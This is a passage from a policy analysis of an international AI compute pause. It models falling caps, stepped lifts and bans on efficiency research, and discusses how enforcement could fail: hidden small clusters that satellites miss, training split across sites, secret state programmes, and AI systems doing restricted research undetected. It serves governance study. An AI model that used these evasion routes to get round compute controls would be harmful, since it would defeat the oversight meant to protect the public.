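The multiplier here counts progress since governments last set the cap. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient in the first year, and governments then cut the cap from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3×10^23. A developer who uses the new methods at the new limit gets the same effective compute as one who used the old methods at the old limit.

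The table applies this rule year by year. The last two rows use the equation from Whitfill and colleagues, with experimental compute frozen and an old rate of 3× a year. The higher β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Efficiency progress | Cap after 1 year (FLOP) | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 5 years | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.3×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 | 4.1×10^21 | 4.2 years |
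| 10× a year | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^19 | 2 years |
| 60× a year | 1.7×10^22 | 2.8×10^20 | 1.3×10^15 | 1.1 years |
| Frozen, β = 0.5 | 4.2×10^23 | 2.3×10^23 | 7.1×10^22 | 16 years |
| Frozen, β = 1 | 4.8×10^23 | 3.1×10^23 | 1.5×10^23 | 90 years |

If the cap fell by a factor of 60 each year, after five years it would allow little more than one second of computation on a single H100. This is mainly a reason not to extend the 60× rate over five years.

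The last column matters because the MIRI draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Once the cap fell to that level, no legal training would be monitored, and the technical body would have no monitored models left to test. Governments would have to lower the monitoring threshold as well.

Regulators should probably plan for progress faster than 3× a year, at least at first. The cap has to stop small models from reaching capabilities that larger models already have, so the relevant rate is catch-up progress. Scher, writing for MIRI, estimates that rate at 20× a year overall. At that rate, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP in about a year and a half. If experimental compute were frozen, reaching that level from the same starting rate would take about six years with β at 0.5 and 33 years with β at 1.

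A wrong estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress would quickly have large effects. If regulators assumed 3× a year and the true rate was 20×, legal models would have 44 times the intended effective compute after two years. By the conversion used above, that is worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly a year of recent progress. If regulators instead assumed 20× and the true rate was 3×, legal models would have one forty-fourth of the intended effective compute after two years.

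### When the limit reaches home computers

Governments would also have to enforce each new limit. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, partly because that many chips would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Once the cap had fallen to a sixteenth of its starting level, a single H100 could reach it in two years, so governments would have to monitor every H100 to keep the same protection. The cap would fall that far in two and a half years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or in 14 months if it improved 10× a year.

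Home computers would be next. The fastest gaming cards have roughly a fifth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. By the same reasoning, one such card could reach the cap in two years of computing after about four years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, or just under two years of progress at 10×. If experimental compute were frozen and the old rate was 3×, the wait would be 14 years if β is 0.5 and 72 years if β is 1. But if gaming cards also became 1.5 times as fast each year, the wait would be only about five or six years for either value of β.

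Above this floor, inspectors can enforce the cap by visiting data centres and tracking specialised chips through a narrow supply chain, but below it they would have to monitor what people do with their own computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that a training limit works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Better algorithms make both conditions less likely to hold. Lowering the cap can in principle restore the second condition, but it cannot make large clusters necessary again.

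Developers could weaken the first condition further by spreading a training run over many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size, although lower limits would make tracking more intrusive. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same problem for inspectors. To detect training that reaches a given capability, they must either monitor a large amount of compute from the start or keep extending their monitoring.

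Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine which parts of enforcement would fail first as the cap fell. They expect controls at declared sites to keep working well, because inspectors there monitor each chip and can cut power to the whole site. Tracking new chips should also remain workable while so few factories can make them.

Finding hidden chips is the weak point, because satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites also leave fewer public records and have fewer staff who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's work as an example of what can be learned from public sources. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total.

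About 120 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at the speeds MIRI assumes, so even the starting cap could not be enforced by satellite. A 10^23 FLOP run would need only a dozen chips for the same time. A falling cap therefore works better against developers who use declared sites than against those who train in secret.

Reaching the floor would not immediately make home computers dangerous, because the cap starts far below the best existing models. If dangerous AI needs ten times the effective compute of Grok 4, one gaming card could train it in two years only after efficiency had improved 400,000-fold. That would take almost 12 years at 3× a year or under six at 10×. A group with 100 cards would need a 4,000-fold improvement, which would take about seven and a half years at 3× or three and a half at 10×.

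### What happens to the stored gains

Lowering the cap restricts which models developers may train without removing their knowledge of how to train more capable ones. Each time efficiency improves and the cap falls to match, the gap widens between the models they are allowed to train and those they could train without the cap.

The table shows this for a laboratory with enough chips for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. All figures for training runs are in effective compute, measured relative to the methods available when the pause began.

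| Efficiency multiplier | Largest legal run, fixed cap | Largest legal run, falling cap | First large run after a lift | Gap with a fixed cap | Gap with a falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10^24 | 10^24 | 5×10^26 | 500× | 500× |
| 6.5× | 6.5×10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3×10^27 | 500× | 3,250× |
| 243× | 2.4×10^26 | 10^24 | 1.2×10^29 | 500× | 121,500× |
| 5,000× | 5×10^27 | 10^24 | 2.5×10^30 | 500× | 2.5 million× |

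People would notice a smaller jump than these gaps suggest, because they would still be using the large models from before the pause. Measured from those models, the jump equals the efficiency multiplier under either kind of cap, as long as the multiplier is below 500.

Once the multiplier exceeds 500, small legal models overtake the old large ones under a fixed cap, so some progress comes during the pause and the jump at the end stays at 500×. A falling cap delays all of the progress until the end, so with a multiplier of 5,000 the final jump would be ten times as large as under a fixed cap. If research goes equally fast under both policies, anyone who shares Belrose's view that sudden jumps are the main danger should therefore prefer a fixed cap in a very long pause.

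However, a falling cap might slow research, and it would reduce the overhang to the extent that it restricted the experiments behind new methods. A limit on single runs would do little at first, because most of the innovations in Barnett's study took no more than 10^22 FLOP in total. It would mainly restrict the newest kind of research, which has used more compute.

Lowering a limit on chips would slow research more. Suppose that governments reduce experimental compute in step with the cap, so that it is halved whenever efficiency doubles. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the efficiency multiplier after T years is then

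A(T) = [1 + (β + λ)gT]^(1/(β + λ))

The symbols are defined as before. With an old rate of 3× and the values of λ that fit past growth (0.84 if β is 1, and 0.42 if β is 0.5), efficiency rises 3.7× to 7.1× in five years. It would rise 6.5× to 14× if experimental compute were only frozen. The jump would shrink from 6–9 months of recent progress to 4–7 months.

This is a modest reduction for such a severe policy. By the fifth year, researchers would have between a seventh and a quarter of the experimental compute they started with. The calculation also leaves out AI systems that do research. If governments let companies keep running existing models for customers, they would also have to stop the companies from using those models to look for better algorithms.

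### Why a falling cap could still help

A falling cap could prevent AI from becoming dangerous during the pause. If dangerous AI needed ten times Grok 4's effective compute, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could legally train it after about eight years if algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, or in less than four years if it grew 10× a year. A falling cap would keep that training run illegal, and inspectors could stop it at any declared site.

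Scher and colleagues chose a cap slightly below the training compute of models such as DeepSeek-V3, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. Lowering the cap over time would preserve that buffer. Lowering the cap would matter even more if governments had set it just below the dangerous level, as Stein-Perlman imagined.

The extra time is valuable if people use it to make AI safer or to prepare for what comes next. But algorithmic gains would still have accumulated by the end of the pause, so governments would need to lift the cap gradually after lowering it.

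A falling cap on training also leaves other routes to more capable AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including letting a model reason for longer, distillation, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3×10^22 FLOP, well within the MIRI draft's separate limit for existing models. Governments would have to lower that limit too, and they would need different rules for longer reasoning.

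The same paper cites Sara Hooker, a researcher who considers hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. A falling cap partly addresses this criticism because regulators can update it. But they would still have to judge how much risk comes with a given amount of compute.

### Costs to permitted uses

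A falling cap could leave developers of harmless AI no worse off than when the pause began, but only if better methods in their own field made up for the lost compute. Many recent algorithmic gains have probably come from better text data and from learning from larger language models, which may do little for a model that predicts protein structures or drives a car. The developer of such a model could face a cap that fell 3× a year while their own methods barely improved.

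As the cap fell, more projects of this kind would need one of the exemptions in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would then have to check more large training runs to make sure nobody was using an approved purpose as cover for general-purpose AI.

Lowering the monitoring line would affect even more people. If it fell a hundredfold, from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP, 16 H100s would cross it in less than two hours. University researchers would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for many routine experiments. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to become more expensive as more people become able to break the rules.

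### Lowering the cap too late

The schedules above assume smooth progress, but a single discovery can equal years of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, or about two years of progress at 3× a year. They are especially concerned that such discoveries might come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable.

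If the cap is reviewed yearly, a discovery of that size just after a review could leave it about seven times too high for almost a year. The director-general's emergency power in the MIRI draft removes the legal delay, but somebody would first have to notice the discovery. A company might keep it secret for commercial reasons and test it in runs too small to need approval. Lowering the cap also would not undo training that had already finished.

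Governments could instead lower the cap before progress happened. To cover a year of progress at 3× and one discovery as large as the Transformer, they would divide the cap by about 22, so it would start at 4.6×10^22 FLOP instead of 10^24. Barnett recommends this kind of caution in *The Closing Window*, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies and governments may recognise it only after passing it. But the safety margin would also restrict harmless projects every year, including years without a major discovery.

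## Whether restricting efficiency research would prevent the jump

A falling cap and a stepped lift both leave researchers free to find better training methods. A research restriction, which is a legal ban or control on work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, is meant to stop the overhang from forming. In the equation from Whitfill and colleagues, it cuts the research input, so the efficiency multiplier rises more slowly. How much this shrinks the jump depends mainly on how many people comply and on whether AI systems carry on the research instead.

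### The research rules in the MIRI draft

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research on training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It also restricts research on ways to train AI outside monitored sites and on better AI chips. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

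A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body classifies restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to review. They must stop prohibited research and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban covers this many activities so that a project split among several countries breaks the rules in each of them. The division can revise the categories as the field changes.

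Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. They support it anyway, mainly because efficiency improves steadily each year, which would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous.

They also fear sudden advances like the Transformer. A compute cap would not reliably prevent one, since according to Barnett, the Transformer took very little compute to develop.

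Scher and colleagues' last reason is that deep learning may not be the only route to dangerous AI. Other approaches might need so little compute that no cap would restrain them. Current models need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests to them that much more efficient methods exist. The draft therefore lets the division extend its rules to other kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired systems, if they start to look promising.

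The possibility of a sudden advance or a new approach makes a stronger case for restricting research itself than steady progress does, because governments could hardly plan for such changes. They could plan for steady progress by measuring it and lifting the cap in steps.

### How governments would check, and how far research might fall

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher asks how governments could confirm that others were obeying restrictions on efficiency research, without taking a view on exactly what those restrictions should forbid. Small tests need few chips, but showing that a method works at scale takes many more, which makes the work easier to detect. Rule-breakers might therefore have promising methods that nobody had tried at scale. Some of those would fail in large runs, and the rest would need testing after the pause was lifted.

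It also helps that the relevant researchers probably number only in the tens of thousands. The MIRI draft counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, and repeats a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Governments could keep in touch with a good share of a field this size. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists starting in 1994.

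Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms and groups them by target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower programmes, intelligence gathering, interviews |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of AI use |
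| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Security for existing algorithms, limits on AI that can do AI research |

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be best at finding covert projects, and automated checks to work best at declared organisations. Several mechanisms, especially those for checking how chips are used, still need much more development. Overall, he is unsure how easy verification would be.

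The review of training runs may be the most useful item on the list for limiting the overhang. It could keep a forbidden method out of the largest data centres even if nobody learned who had found it. Governments could also continue the review after raising the compute limit and approve stored methods one at a time, which would spread their effect over time.

Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its former level under such an agreement, because most people and companies obey the law, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would leave. He calls the estimate speculative, gives no calculation for it, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

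### Putting the estimate into the model

Suppose that research effort drops to a fraction r of its old level when the pause begins and stays there. The equation for frozen experimental compute becomes

A(T) = (1 + β r^λ gT)^(1/β)

The other symbols have the same meanings as before. If the old rate is 3× a year, r is 0.1, and β and λ are both 1, the result after five years is 1 + 0.1 × 1.10 × 5, or about 1.5×. Without the ban, it was 6.5×.

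This calculation treats a fall in effort as an equal fall in experimental compute, the only research input in the main model. The version that also includes human researchers gives the same result if labour and compute fall by the same proportion.

The ban slows research less if λ, which sets how strongly research speed responds to effort, is smaller. A low λ means that many experiments duplicate one another, so losing nine-tenths of them reduces progress by much less than nine-tenths. If β is 0.5, a λ of 0.42 fits past growth, and cutting research effort to a tenth would then leave research running at 38% of its former speed.

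| Five-year pause, old rate 3× a year | Efficiency gain, β = 1 | Efficiency gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No research ban | 6.5× | 14× |
| Effort at 10%, λ = 1 | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| Effort at 10%, λ fitted to past growth | 1.8× | 4.2× |
| Effort at 1%, λ fitted to past growth | 1.1× | 2.0× |

By the conversion used earlier, an efficiency gain of 1.5× to 4.2× with a ban equals between six weeks and five months of recent progress, compared with six to nine months without one. The ban would therefore prevent four or five months of progress at either end of the range. It would prevent much more if laboratories would otherwise have kept expanding their research throughout the pause, since efficiency would then have risen 243×, equal to about 19 months of progress.

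These figures assume that research effort stays low for all five years. If forbidden research began at 10% of the pre-pause level and then grew as fast as research did before the pause, efficiency would rise 25× with β and λ at 1. When research inputs triple every year, a single tenfold cut delays progress by only about two years.

A ban should also make sudden advances rarer. At the past rate of two big scale-dependent discoveries in 11 years, the chance of at least one more during a five-year pause is about 60%. If discoveries became rarer in proportion to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would lower the chance to about 9%. The 9% figure may be too low, since a few gifted people with little compute might account for a large share of such discoveries.

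### A secret programme

Averages don't show who is still doing the research. A state programme could keep everything it found, whereas a thousand isolated rule-breakers could not easily build on each other's results, and none of them would have the full 1.5× gain.

In the extreme case, a secret programme that kept up the full research effort behind the old rate of progress would still achieve efficiency gains of 6.5× to 14× in five years, while everyone else achieved 1.5× to 4.2×. Its methods would be three or four times as efficient as its rivals', a lead of four or five months at the recent pace. Without a ban, researchers might have published the same methods, and nobody would have had that lead. A partly successful ban can therefore make it safer to lift the pause by agreement but more tempting to break it.

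But a programme of that size would need a large share of the world's AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group thinks a country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the model above, a programme with 1.5% of the former research effort would raise efficiency by only 1.2× to 2.2× in five years.

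If a ban left out a major country, researchers there could work openly and at full strength. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to deny chips to countries outside the agreement. Without those chip restrictions, the research rules would do little good.

### When AI systems do the research

Scher's estimate of 1–10% rests on how people behave when they face prison, stigma or the loss of funding, none of which deters an AI system. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. However, governments could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and ethical objections. *The Closing Window* predicts that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective once AI can automate the work.

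The earlier extension of the model, in which AI supplies all the labour and becomes more productive as efficiency rises, shows how much depends on this. The table again assumes five years and an old rate of 3×, with λ = 1 and labour and experimental compute equally important.

| Research by AI systems | Efficiency gain, β = 1 | Efficiency gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 14× | 243× |
| Labour at full strength, experimental compute at 10% | 3.5× | 5.7× |
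| Labour and experimental compute both at 10% | 1.6× | 1.7× |

If the ban also stops AI systems from doing efficiency research, the feedback loop barely starts within five years, but if it fails, the efficiency gain could be enormous. A research restriction is therefore most valuable when AI can do the research, which is also when the strongest reason to expect compliance disappears. Governments would have to control the actions of existing models as well as those of people.

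That is an argument for starting early. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for everyday use of them to advance superintelligence much. That assumption is already out of date, because Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. A pause that began now would probably have to include monitoring of AI use from the first day.

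### What happens when researchers return

When a ban on efficiency research ends, researchers can resume looking for the methods it left undiscovered. In the model with β and λ at 1, it would take them four and a half years at their former level of effort to get from 1.5× to the 6.5× they would have reached without a ban. The ban would therefore replace an immediate jump with several years of ordinary progress, which is an improvement for anyone who shares Belrose's worry about speed.

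The improvement could disappear if research restarted on a much larger scale. With ten times the old research input, the same discoveries would take about five months. Cheaper chips, a larger chip stock or AI researchers could each supply part of that increase. Forethought describes a more extreme case in its warning about Plan A.

Governments would therefore have to limit chips during the ban and let research resume gradually. One option, proposed by the blogger felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop. Governments could raise the caps slowly, adjusting the rate as they learned more.

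A cap on experimental compute would restrict research without making ideas illegal. felipecalerof expects direct limits on what companies, startups and academics may study to be very costly and hard to enforce. If experimental compute were the only research input, capping it at a tenth of its old level would have the same effect in the model as a ban that cut research effort to a tenth. If labour mattered as much as compute and stayed at its old level, efficiency would rise about 2.7× in five years under the same cap. But a compute limit would not stop a theoretical advance or a new approach to AI that runs on ordinary machines.

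### If most progress depends on scale

If most past gains came from scaling up a few old ideas, a ban on efficiency research might add little to a cap. Forethought sees less need for a ban for this reason.

Patel and Han found a rate of 1.6× a year in small experiments, which gives a rough idea of how much a ban could still prevent. Starting from that rate, with β and λ at 1, a five-year pause with frozen experimental compute would bring a gain of 3.3×. Cutting research effort to a tenth would reduce the gain to 1.2×. The ban would then prevent about three and a half months of progress instead of five, so the objection weakens the case for a ban but doesn't remove it.

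Some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which is also a reason to want a ban on efficiency research. Raising the cap in steps only allows a response to these methods after their savings become apparent, whereas a ban would leave laboratories with fewer of them to use in the first large run. But larger runs also make such methods easier to recognise, so the delay might be short once the cap began to rise.

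### Published ideas and safety research

No government can recall ideas that researchers have already published. Methods that laboratories already use are part of the starting level, so they add nothing to the jump. But published ideas whose value nobody has yet noticed could add to it, because someone could try them in a large run after the pause ends, even if efficiency research had been banned.

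New ideas that leak during the pause are a bigger problem, because each leak permanently raises the efficiency everyone can reach. The MIRI draft calls for governments to set up secure channels for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. Scher also wants laboratories to protect the methods they now keep secret. He thinks outsiders could still learn whatever the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Such security would delay a forbidden project but not stop it.

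The overlap between safety and capability research is harder to deal with. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both easier to control and more useful. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose expects alignment research to stall under a pause, and a research ban could make this worse by forbidding some of the experiments a pause would still allow.

The draft's controlled category would let safety work with some effect on capabilities go ahead under supervision. However, Article VIII has no separate exemption for safety research, so much would depend on the division's rulings. Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Officials who fear a breakthrough would have reason to refuse permission in doubtful cases.

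The harm to safety research could outweigh the benefit of a smaller jump. In Gan's model of a pause, most of the reduction in risk comes from safety research that laboratories do while they wait. A ban that made the jump four months smaller when the pause ended, but held back much of that research for five years, would do more harm than good.

### Legal costs

Article VIII would make it illegal to teach or publish some material that many universities now treat as ordinary computer science. Scher thinks the penalties could include prison, and warns that governments might use the new powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander thinks governments could slow algorithmic progress with little sacrifice, but that stopping it entirely might require seemingly authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

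*Restricting Dangerous Research* reviews past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological work. The closest precedent in American law for restricting efficiency research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person works it out. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb might have settled it, but the government dropped the case. Secrecy about weapons also affects far fewer people than would a ban on improving a technology that a billion people use.

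If experimental compute were frozen and people did all the research, restricting efficiency research would gain four or five months, a small benefit for the burdens it would impose. The restrictions are easier to justify if research would otherwise keep expanding, if AI systems are about to take it over, or if the pause has to last for decades.

### The three remedies compared

The table covers a five-year pause and assumes that algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year beforehand, that experimental compute is frozen, and that a research restriction cuts research effort to a tenth. "Drift" is the rise in effective compute that developers can reach under the cap. The chip figures for "breakout" are the number of H100s needed to train, in 100 days, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP before the pause. That number is 29,000 at the start of the pause.

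| Remedy | Drift during the pause | Jump at the lift | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed cap, sudden end) | 6.5×–14× | 6–9 months of progress at once | 2,100–4,500 H100s |
| Falling cap | None, if regulators judge the rate correctly | 6–9 months at once | Same as with no remedy |
| Stepped lift | 6.5×–14× | 6–9 months, spread over 1–1.5 years | Same as with no remedy |
| Research restriction | 1.5×–4.2× | 1.5–5 months at once | 6,900–19,000 H100s, but no improvement against a secret programme at full effort |

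Of the three policies, only a research restriction helps in every column, but its figures are the least certain because they all rest on Scher's informal estimate. A falling cap and a stepped lift require an accurate measure of progress at declared sites, whereas a research restriction requires tens of thousands of people, and increasingly AI systems, to stop doing something that is hard to observe.

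Even a partly effective restriction would make the other two remedies easier to carry out. If efficiency rose only 1.5× to 4.2× over five years, governments would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to between 2.4×10^23 and 6.5×10^23, still well above the level below which the draft requires no approval. Raising the cap in steps back to the scale of Grok 4 would take one or two steps, or six months to a year.
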